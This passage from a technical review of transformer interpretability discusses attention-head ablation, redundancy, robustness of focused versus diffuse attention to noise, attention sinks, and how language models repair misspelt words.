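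Removing a head can do more harm than fixing it, even when the head is easy to fix. When Li, Tai and colleagues fixed half of the heads and continued training, perplexity rose by 2.5% if they chose the low-variance heads and by 3.6% if they chose heads at random, with the same number in each layer. Removing the same low-variance heads raised it by 3.0%, so even a fixed average of the text was useful. They also tried removing the heads that ranked lowest on a version of Michel's importance score. This gave the small model lower perplexity than either fixing or removing the low-variance heads, so the heads that were easiest to fix were not the most dispensable. In a model with a billion parameters, fixing low-variance heads and removing low-importance ones gave almost the same perplexity, 12.51 and 12.53.

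The fixed heads even helped on one test of memory. The researchers trained several versions of the small model to look up values in a list of 8 pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs in a text of the same length. The version with fixed heads got 54% right, while the ordinary model and the pruned ones got 26% to 29%. Pruned models did better when only the text got longer.

Most of these figures come from models that had time to adjust. Fixing a quarter of the heads at the end of training, with no further updates, raised perplexity by 8.2%. Most robustness experiments disable heads in a finished model, so they are closer to this case.

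### Two equally focused heads

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* is a counterexample to any simple link between how focused a head is and how much it matters. TabPFN-2.5 predicts one column of a table from the others. The paper examined the three heads in each of its 18 layers that carry information between columns, using two artificial tasks. The answer was a × b + c in the first task and the square of the sum of 50 numbers in the second.

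In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were almost equally focused. Disabling head 2 changed the model's predictions by 0.076 standard deviations on the first task and 0.066 on the second, while disabling head 0 had almost no effect on either. On the first task, head 2's effect in this layer was about five times that of either of the other two heads in any layer.

Each layer has its own head 2, and comparing these heads shows that lower entropy did not identify the one whose loss did the most harm. On both tasks, the most focused head 2 among those whose entropy the paper reports was in the seventh layer. But disabling head 2 did the most harm in the first layer on one task and in the seventeenth on the other.

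Heads 0 and 1 were diffuse in most layers, with normalised entropies above 0.6, and their largest effects were between 0.015 and 0.035. This fits the broader tendency for the most important heads to be focused. But both tasks are artificial, and in the first each head had only four tokens to attend to, so the size of the gap may be a poor guide to language models.

### Local heads in video models

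The largest ablation study of the group, *Beyond Head Importance*, concerns distance. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) examined four video transformers with 384 heads each. In each trial, they disabled a random quarter of the heads by mean ablation, trained a simple classifier on the model's remaining output, and recorded how much its accuracy fell. They ran 3,000 trials for each model and task. A head's importance was the average fall in accuracy over the roughly 750 trials that disabled it.

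In V-JEPA, the most closely studied of the four models, disabling the most important quarter of the heads lowered action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, while disabling the least important quarter raised it by 3.9 points. Heads with a short spatial attention distance tended to be more important in all four models, but the relation was weak. Even when importance was predicted from seven properties of each V-JEPA head, including its spatial and temporal attention distances, the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with actual importance.

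Local heads mattered much more as a group. Disabling the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial distance lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, 9.3 more than disabling the quarter ranked most important. The two groups did not overlap much. In two of the other three models, disabling local heads also hurt action recognition more than disabling important ones, and in the third it hurt about equally.

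Yang, Liu and Nie attribute this to short steps adding up over layers. They kept either the more local half of the heads or the less local half, made a small change to a patch in the middle of the video, and measured how far its effects spread. In the early layers, the change affected distant patches more strongly when they kept the less local heads, but in later layers the effect was stronger with the more local ones. A head that attends only to nearby patches can pass on information that other heads have already brought there, so a chain of local heads can reach across the whole picture.

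The researchers then gave the disabled heads a fixed attention pattern that depended only on the distance and direction between patches. This recovered 56% of the lost accuracy for the most spatially local quarter of heads, leaving a loss of about 19 points, and 75% for the most temporally local quarter. It recovered only 27% for the most important quarter, leaving a loss of about 25 points. Much of what local heads do is therefore fixed averaging over a neighbourhood, while the individually important heads depend more on attention that varies with the input.

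None of this shows that focused heads matter more than diffuse ones, because the study did not measure entropy. A head that split its attention equally between a patch and its four nearest neighbours would be very local, and its effective number of tokens would be 5. Its normalised entropy over the 196 patches of one time slice would be 0.30, which looks focused, although the head has no single target.

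The fixed patterns also worked on very different heads in the two studies. In the small language model, the heads that were easiest to replace with fixed patterns were diffuse and mostly long-range. In V-JEPA, fixed patterns did well for local heads. In both groups, position alone seems to largely determine where the heads attend.

### Redundancy and self-repair

These results also show why disabling one head at a time can understate what a group does. Suppose two heads carry the same clue to the last token, and the model needs only one copy. Removing either head alone would not change performance, but removing both would lower it by 12 points. Testing them one at a time would therefore give each head a score of 0. The heads are redundant because both carried the clue before either was removed.

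Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, found a great deal of redundancy among the 144 heads of DINOv2, an image model. They kept a few heads unchanged, removed the rest and retrained most of the remaining network. The model classified 75% of images correctly with six selected heads, compared with 82% with 48. Six heads chosen at random still gave 62%. The heads kept most often were of several kinds, including some that average over a neighbourhood, some that single out a few isolated patches and some that trace complex shapes.

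The importance of a head depends on which other heads are still working. Once the spare heads were gone, single heads could become vital. In one model with 12 heads left, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 53.6%.

Li, Tai and colleagues give a direct comparison for language. Fixing the low-variance heads one at a time raised perplexity by an average of 0.058%. If these increases added up, fixing 36 such heads would raise it by about 2.1%, but fixing 36 together raised it by 5.1%. Choosing the heads whose replacement changed the residual stream least gave a smaller immediate increase, 4.1%, but a slightly larger one after further training (0.79% against 0.67%). Neither the effect of fixing single heads nor the immediate effect of fixing the group predicted which selection method would do better after further training.

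Diffuse heads may be more redundant than focused heads, because two diffuse heads that average over much the same text could well supply similar information, while focused heads with different targets supply different information. If so, removing single heads would understate the role of diffuse heads more than that of focused heads, and a fair comparison would have to remove groups of equal size. Removing single heads can also understate the role of other kinds of head, as the chains of local heads in video models show.

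Self-repair differs from redundancy because later components change what they do after the removal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a related process in whole layers. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3, each layer in much of the network partly cancelled what the previous layer had added. The cosine between the two additions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Doubling a layer's addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the addition often led the next layer to add something in the same direction, especially early in the network, and so make up part of the loss.

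Removing a head may therefore have little effect because the next layer would have cancelled some of its output anyway, or because that layer now supplies some of what is missing. Patrawala and colleagues did not test single heads, and they caution that removing a whole contribution puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They found no such cancellation between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, which several of the single-head robustness experiments used. So the same ablation could have a different effect in GPT-2 than in Llama, even if the heads had the same function.

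## Why might spreading attention protect against noise, and when would it not?

Diffuse heads seem less necessary than focused ones when the input is clean, but they could still matter when the text is damaged. The usual argument is that averaging over many tokens cancels out errors in individual tokens. This works when the errors are independent and the tokens carry much the same information. It fails when a single token holds the answer, and it doesn't account for errors that change where a head attends.

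### Averaging out independent errors

Suppose corruption adds a random error to every token's value. The errors are zero on average, have the same variance σ² and are independent of one another. A head with weights p₁ to pₙ adds up p₁ times the first error, p₂ times the second, and so on. Multiplying a random number by p multiplies its variance by p², and the variances of independent numbers add up, so

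variance of the output error = σ² Σ pᵢ²

For head A, the squared weights sum to 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, so about 83% of the variance remains. For head B, they sum to 10 × 0.1², so 10% remains. This fraction is one divided by the effective number of tokens. Measured by standard deviation, the error in head A's output is 91% as large as the error in a single value, and head B's is 32% as large. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on how strongly attention can react to its input. One term in that bound is smallest when the weights are uniform.

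Reducing the error helps little if the head also loses the information. If only token 2 holds the clue the model needs, head A passes on 91% of it and head B only 10%. The table compares the strength of the clue with the standard deviation of the error, on a scale where a single undiluted value scores 1.

| Tokens that carry the clue | Clue relative to error, head A | Clue relative to error, head B |
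|---|---|---|
| Token 2 only | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Token 2 and two others | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Token 2 and three others | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| All ten | 1.10 | 3.16 |

Head B scores higher than head A when at least four of the ten tokens carry the clue. The ideal head in each row would divide its attention evenly among the tokens with the clue and ignore the rest, and its score would be the square root of the number of tokens with the clue. Spreading attention to other tokens dilutes the clue. The calculation also favors head B because it leaves out the unrelated content that those other tokens add to the mixture, even on clean text.

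*Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Teo and colleagues, 2024) builds a model around this trade-off. It treats attention as a kind of regression in which each token is a data point. The key is the point's location, and the value is an unknown function of the key, plus noise. A head estimates the function at the query by averaging the values of nearby keys. Including more keys reduces the effect of noise but introduces bias if the function changes over the wider area. The model therefore widens the area only in directions where the function seems to change little. It estimates this from how much each coordinate of the value vectors changes between layers, and gives the less variable coordinates less influence on the scores.

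They trained small language models on clean Wikipedia text, then replaced 2.5% of the test words with "AAA". This raised the perplexity of an ordinary transformer from 34.3 to 74.6, and that of their own model from 32.0 to 52.6. A rival design that replaces averages with medians of means reached 52.1 on the same damaged text, so reshaping the neighbourhood is not the only way to get this benefit. In a small image classifier, their method raised accuracy under three kinds of deliberate attack by 2.0, 3.1 and 8.2 percentage points. Because the experiments compare whole models, they are better evidence for averaging over the right tokens than for diffuse heads.

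### A single damaged token

A typo usually damages a few tokens badly and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose one of the ten tokens, chosen at random, is corrupted. Both heads give it an average weight of 0.1, but head A gives it 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.91 the other time, while head B gives it 0.1 every time.

Which head is safer depends on how the harm grows with the share of bad information:

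- If harm is proportional to the share, the two heads do equally badly on average.
- If it grows with the square of the share, head A does about 8.3 times as much harm on average.
- If the model copes with up to 20% bad information and fails above that, head A causes a failure one time in ten and head B never does.
- If the model copes with only 5%, head B causes a failure every time and head A still only one time in ten.

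The focused head can do better when more tokens are bad. If five of the ten tokens are bad, half of head B's mixture always comes from bad tokens, but half the time head A takes only 5% of its mixture from them.

Real typos are more likely in long words, which have more letters to get wrong. A focused head that targets long content words will therefore encounter corrupted tokens more often than these calculations suggest. But a layer can spread its risk without any diffuse heads. If ten focused heads attended to ten different tokens, one corrupted token would ruin the output of one head and barely affect the other nine.

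Whole models seem to behave more like head A. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured how strongly each token influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on texts of 256 tokens. Between five and ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens had the most, though every token had some. An error in a random place would therefore usually do little harm but occasionally a lot. However, the study measured how the output responds to tiny changes, and a typo can replace a token's vector altogether.

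### Errors in the attention scores

So far the weights have stayed the same. Corruption also changes queries and keys, which changes the scores and so the weights. If one token has score s and the exponentials of all the other scores add up to R, its weight is a = eˢ/(eˢ + R). The derivative of this with respect to s is

eˢR/(eˢ + R)² = a(1 − a)

The sensitivity of a token's attention weight to small changes in its own score is 0.082 for token 2 in head A and 0.09 for any token in head B. For a head that divides its attention evenly between two tokens, it is 0.25. Heads A and B are about equally insensitive to small errors in the scores, head A because its target scores far higher than the other tokens, and head B because each of its tokens has little weight.

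*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that attention weights change at most half as much as the scores, if both changes are measured the same way. The worst case requires a weight of one half. In tests that added small random errors to real attention scores, the largest ratio of weight change to score change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. Some heads therefore come very close to the worst case, but these figures are maxima over many heads and tokens, so they don't show how common such cases are.

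*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter limit for any particular set of weights. If a₁ and a₂ are the two largest weights, the limit is a₁(1 − a₁ + a₂). It is 0.091 for head A, 0.1 for head B and 0.5 for the evenly split head. It approaches zero as attention concentrates on a single token, and it equals 1/n when attention is uniform over n tokens. The most vulnerable heads are therefore those that split most of their attention about evenly between two tokens.

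Large errors have a different effect. The next table shows how a token's weight changes when its score falls and the other scores stay the same.

| Fall in the token's score | Token 2 in head A | One of two equal candidates | Any token in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A focused head with a clear target withstands a small error but not a big one, and a fall of about 4.5 would erase head A's lead. Typos may well cause errors that large. If a typo turns "young" into the tokens "you" and "neg", neither token has the key that a head matching "young" needs. When a focused head has two close candidates, even a small error can switch it from one to the other, though this hardly changes the output if the two tokens have similar values.

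Haris and colleagues proved a related result for the most focused heads possible, in which each token takes everything from one other token. They add noise to all the inputs at once, so that the clean and noisy versions have a correlation of ρ, and calculate how well the head's outputs on the two versions agree. As a share of its noise-free level, the agreement is

ρ × s(ρ)

where s(ρ) is the probability that the head still selects the same token. If the selection never changes, the head passes the noise on without amplifying or reducing it. If ρ is 0.9 and the head selects the same token 60% of the time, the agreement is only 54%. Noise affects each score twice, through the query and through the key, so the clean and noisy scores have a correlation of only ρ², or 0.81 here. The proof assumes random inputs, random weights and very long vectors, and it leaves out the residual stream. It also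 says nothing about diffuse heads, so it explains what makes a focused head stable without showing which kind is more stable.

Yudin and colleagues show that a head's sensitivity is at most the size of its value matrix multiplied by the sum of two terms, one for errors in the values and one for errors in the scores. The value term is 1 when each of N tokens attends evenly to all N, and also when each attends to a different single token. Focus is most dangerous when many tokens attend to the same one, because a single error then appears in many places. The value term rises to √N only when all N tokens do this.

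They also trained image classifiers with a penalty that pushes each head toward either focused or diffuse attention and away from the vulnerable range between them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under one form of deliberate attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. A variant that leaves more room for even attention over several top tokens reached 15.5% under attack with no loss of clean accuracy. This supports the theory, although attacks are designed to find the most harmful change, unlike ordinary noise.

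### When a small change should matter

*On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) gives the most general proof. If the input vectors stay within a bounded region, attention's output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. The result also covers two inputs of different lengths, so it applies to typos that add a token. Without a bounded region, no such constant exists for ordinary attention, so *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proposes a variant based on distances that does have one.

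The constant is too loose to compare focused heads with diffuse ones, and it also seems to be missing a term. If a head gave every possible token the same score, its output would be the average of the tokens, which would change when the tokens changed, but the printed formula would give a change of zero.

Stability can also be a fault. Kassner and Schütze found that language models often complete "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with the same word, "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that attention may be too smooth here, so that adding one word changes the model's representation too little to change its answer. This is only a hypothesis, but the arithmetic of head B fits it. Replacing one word in ten changes a tenth of its mixture, whether the new word is a typo or reverses the meaning of the sentence. A model made only of such heads would have trouble ignoring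 typos while still noticing words that reverse the meaning.

### Correlated errors and many layers

The case for averaging depends heavily on independence. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the output error becomes

σ² [r + (1 − r) Σ pᵢ²]

When r is 0.5, head A keeps 91% of the variance and head B keeps 55%, so head B's advantage falls from more than eightfold to less than twofold. Neither head reduces an error that is the same in every token, because the weights sum to 1.

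Errors in text are probably often correlated. Tao and colleagues found that one wrong character can change several neighbouring tokens, so a head that spreads its attention over the last five tokens may be averaging over five parts of the same mistake. The correlation should also grow with depth. Once heads in the early layers copy from a damaged token, many positions contain a little of the same error, and averaging over them later does not remove it.

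The damaged token may also be the one that receives the information, as when the model has to recover the meaning of a misspelt word from its context. The token's query is then wrong, which can change all its attention scores at once. Nielsen and colleagues cover errors in the query and prove that the upper bound on the resulting output error is lower for their method than for ordinary attention, though this does not guarantee a smaller error. Even if the head averages information from the other tokens perfectly, the damaged token's vector remains in the residual stream, because the head's output is added to it and does not replace it.

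Longer texts make attention more sensitive overall. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the sensitivity of an attention layer can grow with the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, it grew more slowly, roughly with the fourth root. Attention on a text 100 times as long would be ten times as sensitive in the worst case and about three times as sensitive at the observed rate.

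Repeated averaging also has a drawback, because it tends to make tokens more alike. If every token could see the whole text and took on only its even average, all the tokens would be identical after one layer. The residual stream prevents this extreme but doesn't remove the tendency.

### Attention sinks as a limit on the spread of errors

Attention sinks may counteract this tendency. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn sinks to avoid mixing tokens too much, and that sinks also limit how far a change to one token spreads.

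Their argument follows information along paths through the layers. A change in token 3 might reach token 7 in one layer and token 10 in the next. In a model with L layers, they prove that

influence of one token on another ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path)

where C is a constant for the model and the weights are totals over the heads in a layer, with an allowance for the residual stream. Head E, which puts 0.82 on the first token, gives each ordinary token a weight of 0.02, while head B gives each one 0.1. One step through head E therefore passes on a fifth as much of an error as one step through head B, and two steps pass on a twenty-fifth. The sink itself stays clean unless the damage is at the very start of the text. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the first token in a GPT-style model never receives information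 from any other token.

The proof treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out errors in the scores. A sink should also protect against these errors. If an ordinary token's score rises by 1, its weight goes from 0.02 to 0.05 in head E, but from 0.10 to 0.23 in head B.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which left the number of tokens the same. They compared the model's internal vectors before and after the change, both with and without the usual marker at the start of the text. Without the marker, the change spread much further, and the heads they show had much smoother attention patterns.

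This evidence is weaker than it looks, both because it comes from one word in one passage and because removing the marker may simply break the model. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a marker always at the start. Removing the marker nearly eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model they trained without a fixed marker used the first ordinary token as its sink and had a loss of 2.70. A better test would compare two working models, one of which had learned to do without sinks.

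Their other evidence is about when sinks appear. They expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, where information has more paths to follow. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Small models trained on stretches of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches had many, though their losses were similar. Both results fit the theory, but neither measures robustness.

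One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how an attention sink could help a focused head. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the sink, the marker at the start of the sequence, which has the smallest value vector in the example, so the head adds very little. When its target is missing, a head like this can safely default to the sink instead of dividing its attention between two poor candidates. It is still vulnerable to noise near the point where it switches between the target and the sink, because the two then have similar weights.

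Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink's value vector opposes those of the other tokens. To test this, they set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the directions of the heads' outputs. With the sink intact, small outputs pointed across or against the general direction of the ordinary tokens. If they are right, head E's large weight on the first token would protect the model both by shrinking the other tokens' contributions and by opposing what is left of them.

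The same mechanism could also hinder repair. If a later token has to combine "you" and "neg" with the surrounding words, a head that puts 82% of its attention on the sink can supply little of the necessary information.

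## Do language models repair misspelt words with focused heads or diffuse ones?

The two most detailed studies of misspelt input seem to give opposite answers, but they measured different things, so both sets of measurements could be right. Tsuji and colleagues measured how widely heads spread their attention and found that typos mostly make them spread it more widely. They concluded that language models repair typos by drawing on the wider context. *Word Form Matters* measured where the attention went, and reports that models hardly use the context and rely on heads that attend to the pieces of the damaged word. The few, messy ablations give little evidence that the heads whose attention widens have a special role in repairing typos, and somewhat better evidence that heads that join the pieces of a word do.

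### The search for typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues gave ten models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines ("cygnet"). They tested three versions of Gemma 2, three of Llama 3 and four of Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. From 62,643 definitions in WordNet, a database of English words, they kept the 5,000 that each model answered most confidently, or 1,000 for the Llama models, so every model scored 100% on the correctly spelt definitions.

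Each typo was a random letter or digit inserted into the token that mattered most to the answer. Ordinary typos also fall on unimportant words, so they should do less harm. One typo lowered accuracy to between 90% and 96% in eight of the models, to 86% in the smallest Gemma and to 69% in the smallest Llama.

A model can recognise a misspelt word and still give the wrong answer. Given "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge" instead of "gruel", so it had evidently recognised the misspelt word. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model repaired the typo, because it could have ignored the typo and worked from the rest of the definition.

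The researchers then looked for heads that behave differently when a typo is present. They scored each head's concentration by its divergence from uniform attention, as a share of the maximum, added up over the tokens of the prompt and averaged over prompts. They did this for the misspelt definitions, the clean ones and the split ones, which are spelt correctly but cut into as many tokens as the misspelt version. A head's response to typos is

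Δh = typo score − max(clean score, split score)

A head with a positive Δh is more focused on misspelt text than on either control, and a head with a negative Δh is more diffuse on misspelt text than on at least one control. Tsuji and colleagues expected to find heads of both kinds, and defined typo heads as those with the largest Δh in either direction.

The heads that responded most strongly all widened their attention. Δh averaged between −0.0032 and −0.0053 in the ten models, and the largest negative values were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. With 16 typos in each definition, the averages were seven to eight times as large, from −0.022 to −0.040, and mostly the same heads ranked highest.

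### What the models lose without their typo heads

The researchers next disabled the 1.5% of heads with the largest Δh (3, 10 and 22 heads in the three Gemma models). They chose these heads using 100 questions and tested the models on the rest. For comparison, they also disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the five models that still worked after both ablations. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

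| Model | Heads disabled | Clean | One typo | Gap | Corruption-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100 | 86 | 14 | |
| | Random heads | 87 | 80 | 7 | −7 |
| | Typo heads | 81 | 75 | 6 | −8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100 | 93 | 7 | |
| | Random heads | 80 | 76 | 4 | −3 |
| | Typo heads | 89 | 81 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100 | 95 | 5 | |
| | Random heads | 35 | 33 | 2 | −3 |
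| | Typo heads | 69 | 67 | 2 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 100 | 92 | 8 | |
| | Random heads | 97 | 88 | 9 | 1 |
| | Typo heads | 46 | 41 | 5 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 100 | 92 | 8 | |
| | Random heads | 55 | 53 | 2 | −6 |
| | Typo heads | 39 | 37 | 2 | −6 |

If typo heads mainly repaired typos, disabling them would widen the performance gap between clean and misspelt inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap instead shrank from 14 points to 6, and disabling random heads had a similar effect. The gap widened only in Gemma 2 9B, from 7 points to 8, whereas disabling random heads narrowed it to 4. This is the only result that hints at a typo-specific role, but the one-point rise is within the rounding of the published figures, and the comparison uses only one random selection of heads.

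A shrinking gap is weaker evidence against such a role than it looks. Suppose an ablation made Gemma 2 2B fail on a random 19% of questions, whether or not they contained a typo. Accuracy would be 81% on clean questions and 70% on misspelt ones, so the gap would shrink from 14 points to 11 even though the heads had nothing to do with typos. The measured gap of 6 points is smaller still, probably because the questions the model still answers correctly after an ablation are the easy ones, which it also tends to get right when they contain a typo.

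Dividing the accuracy on misspelt questions by the accuracy on clean ones corrects for the first of these problems. In Gemma 2 9B, this ratio was 93% with all heads, 91% without the typo heads and 95% without random ones. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it was 92%, 89% and 91%. In the other three models, the ratio rose without the typo heads. So typo heads may help a little with misspelt text in particular in two of the five models, but they contribute much more to accuracy in general. In Qwen 2.5 3B, removing them lowered accuracy on correctly spelt definitions by 54 points, compared with 3 points for random heads.

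The two larger Gemma models did better with their typo heads removed than with random heads removed. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that many heads cooperate to fix typos in the larger models, while a few specific heads do it in the smallest. Alternatively, the randomly chosen heads may have included some that the larger models need for everything.

The remaining five models, three Llamas and the two largest Qwens, answered at most 18% of clean questions correctly when either group of heads was disabled. One Llama model answered "bridge" followed by a long string of "and"s, and gave only "s" where the answer was "solar". With accuracy this low, the gap can't show whether the heads had a special role. The researchers suggest that these models failed because their training did not include dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But Gemma's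 training didn't include dropout either, so the cause is still unclear. Mean ablation might have disrupted the models less.

Tsuji and colleagues also searched the MLPs for neurons that were more active on misspelt text, and disabled the top 0.5%. In three of the four Qwen models, scores then fell by 4 or 5 points more on misspelt definitions than on clean ones, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect. In the other seven models, the difference was zero or reversed. So at least in Qwen, the evidence for a typo-specific role is better for neurons than for heads.

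### Does wider attention mean repair?

Even a vital typo head may be focused, because Δh measures only the change in spread. A focused head can become slightly less focused, possibly because the typo has damaged it. Suppose a typo lowers the attention score of head A's target by 1. The weight on the target falls from 0.91 to 0.79, and the normalised divergence falls from 0.78 to 0.57. If the head's divergence was 0.78 on both controls, this token would lower its Δh by 0.21, even though the typo has only weakened the head's attention to its target.

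Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish heads that fix typos from heads that typos disrupt. For instance, one of the typo heads in Gemma 2 9B normally identifies sentence boundaries, and they could not tell whether it also detects typos or works less well when the text contains one.

Attention sinks make Δh still harder to interpret. Most of the typo heads attend strongly to the marker at the start of the text, and the researchers included that marker when they computed Δh from the raw weights. Head E from the earlier examples puts 0.82 on such a sink and 0.02 on each of nine other tokens. Suppose a typo makes it move 0.30 from the sink to one piece of the damaged word. Its normalised divergence falls from 0.62 to 0.42, which counts as wider attention. But that piece's share of the attention on ordinary tokens rises from 11% to 67%, so the head's attention within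 the text has become much narrower.

The formula is also biased towards negative values. A head gets a positive Δh only if it is more focused on the typo than on both controls, and a negative one if it is less focused on the typo than on at least one of them. If the three scores came in random order, two thirds of heads would have a negative Δh. A head can even get a large negative Δh when the typo hardly affects it. For example, a head that scores 0.40 on clean text, 0.41 on misspelt text and 0.50 on split text has a Δh of −0.09 because it responds to the unusual but correctly spelt division into tokens.

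The stronger response to 16 typos doesn't remove this doubt, because the control text matched to 16 typos also has more split words. The tilt could well account for some of the negative average, but we can't tell how much without separate figures for the differences from the clean and split inputs.

The most convincing example of repair from context is another head, in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B. It links words with related meanings, which could help the model interpret the typo in the definition "not refined or pbrocessed". When Tsuji and colleagues corrected the head's attention weights for the length of the value vectors, its attention to the start marker disappeared and the links between words became clearer. If this head does help with the typo, it does so by attending to a few relevant words, so it is more like head A than head B.

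### Scrambled words with and without context

*Word Form Matters* varied the damage to a word separately from the amount of context around it. The researchers took passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and chose target words of at least ten letters that form a single token. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters between the first and the last, so that "relationship" became, for example, "relatinioshp". They also replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the surrounding words with underscores. This gave 25 combinations, which they tested on 7,556 examples.

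They measure repair by the cosine similarity between two vectors in the same layer, one at the last piece of the scrambled word and one at the original word. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The main tests used Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and a smaller set of tests on three more Llama and Qwen models gave consistent results.

In the final layer, the similarity was almost perfect when a quarter of a word's inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the similarity for badly scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers, as if the model had begun to treat them as different words.

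Context made almost no difference. For lightly scrambled words, the curves for different amounts of context nearly coincided, with a slight drop when every surrounding word was missing. For fully scrambled words in the 3-billion-parameter model, where one would expect context to help most, the curves still coincided.

This is good evidence that the vector at the damaged word depends mainly on its letters, but weaker evidence that the model as a whole makes little use of context. The words after "relatinioshp" could not affect the measurement, because no token in these models can draw on later ones. The measurement would also miss it if the model recovered the word's meaning at a later token by combining the damaged word with its surroundings. The models also did not have to answer anything, so the study can't show whether low similarity leads to mistakes.

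To see which heads were involved, the researchers added up the attention from the last piece of the word to all of its pieces, including itself. In every model, this total rose as the word was scrambled more. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, heads 2 and 3 of the first layer attended to the word's pieces whenever it was scrambled, while heads 14, 24 and 25 of the final layer did so however it was spelt. The researchers call these heads form-sensitive. Removing all the context from the 3-billion-parameter model's input left the overall pattern across layers unchanged.

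Some of this rise occurs simply because scrambling splits the word into more tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives an undamaged one-token word a weight of 0.01. If scrambling breaks the word into four pieces, the text has 103 tokens and the pieces together get 4/103, or about 0.039. The head's attention to the word has nearly quadrupled, though it is still spread evenly over all the tokens. The study has no control for this, such as the split inputs used by Tsuji and colleagues. It also did not disable any heads, so it does not show that the form-sensitive ones are needed.

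Context may have mattered so little because a word's letters almost always identify it, even when the inner ones are scrambled. A model that can use the letters therefore has little left to learn from context. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted how many words become identical if one keeps the first and last letters and ignores the order of the rest, as "form" and "from" do. They found only 1,372 among the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Such collisions are presumably even rarer among words of ten letters or more.

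When the letters fit more than one word, context usually shows which is right. Sperduti and Moreo masked the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates, such as "form" and "from". It chose correctly 96.6% of the time, although it did worse than chance on some pairs (39% for "spectre" against "sceptre"). The rest of each sentence was spelt correctly, so this shows how informative clean context is, not how well BERT reads scrambled text.

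Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text in which the inner letters of every word were in alphabetical order. The first model averaged 0.712 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the second averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second reached 0.709. When they sorted the first and last letters too, the score stayed at 0.694 however long they trained. This fits the idea that the first and last letters matter. But each word always turned into the same string, so these models could learn the strings as new vocabulary and never had to repair a misspelling. Sperduti and Moreo did not examine attention heads, so we can't tell from their results which kind of head a model uses to read scrambled words.

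### Heads that join the pieces of a word

A small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B disabled attention heads, starting with L0H3 (layer 0, head 3), which carries information between tokens of the same word. When asked what "comptuer" meant, the intact model described a computer. With the head's output set to zero, the model answered that the word was a verb meaning "to be a part of something". The same ablation had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

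The experimenter then disabled every head in turn. On a small set of sentences with typos, L0H3 had the largest effect on the model's prediction error, but several other heads mattered too. One of these, in the last layer, continues repeated sequences, and it mattered just as much when the spelling was correct. In a simpler test, the model had to correct misspelt words without any useful context. Only L0H3 had a sizeable effect on how strongly the model preferred the right word to a repetition of the misspelling.

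This is the clearest case of a head that a model needs for typos but apparently not for ordinary text. If both papers number heads the same way, it may also be one of the form-sensitive heads in *Word Form Matters*, which lists head 3 of the first layer in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two findings would then support each other, since one is based on where the head attends and the other on what happens when it is removed.

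However, the final test used only words with their first two letters swapped, and only those that the intact model got right. It also disabled one head at a time, so it could have missed heads whose work another head can take over. Disabling more heads can do much more damage. The same model could still write sensible sentences without L0H3, but Tsuji and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 7% or less by removing about eight heads (1.5%).

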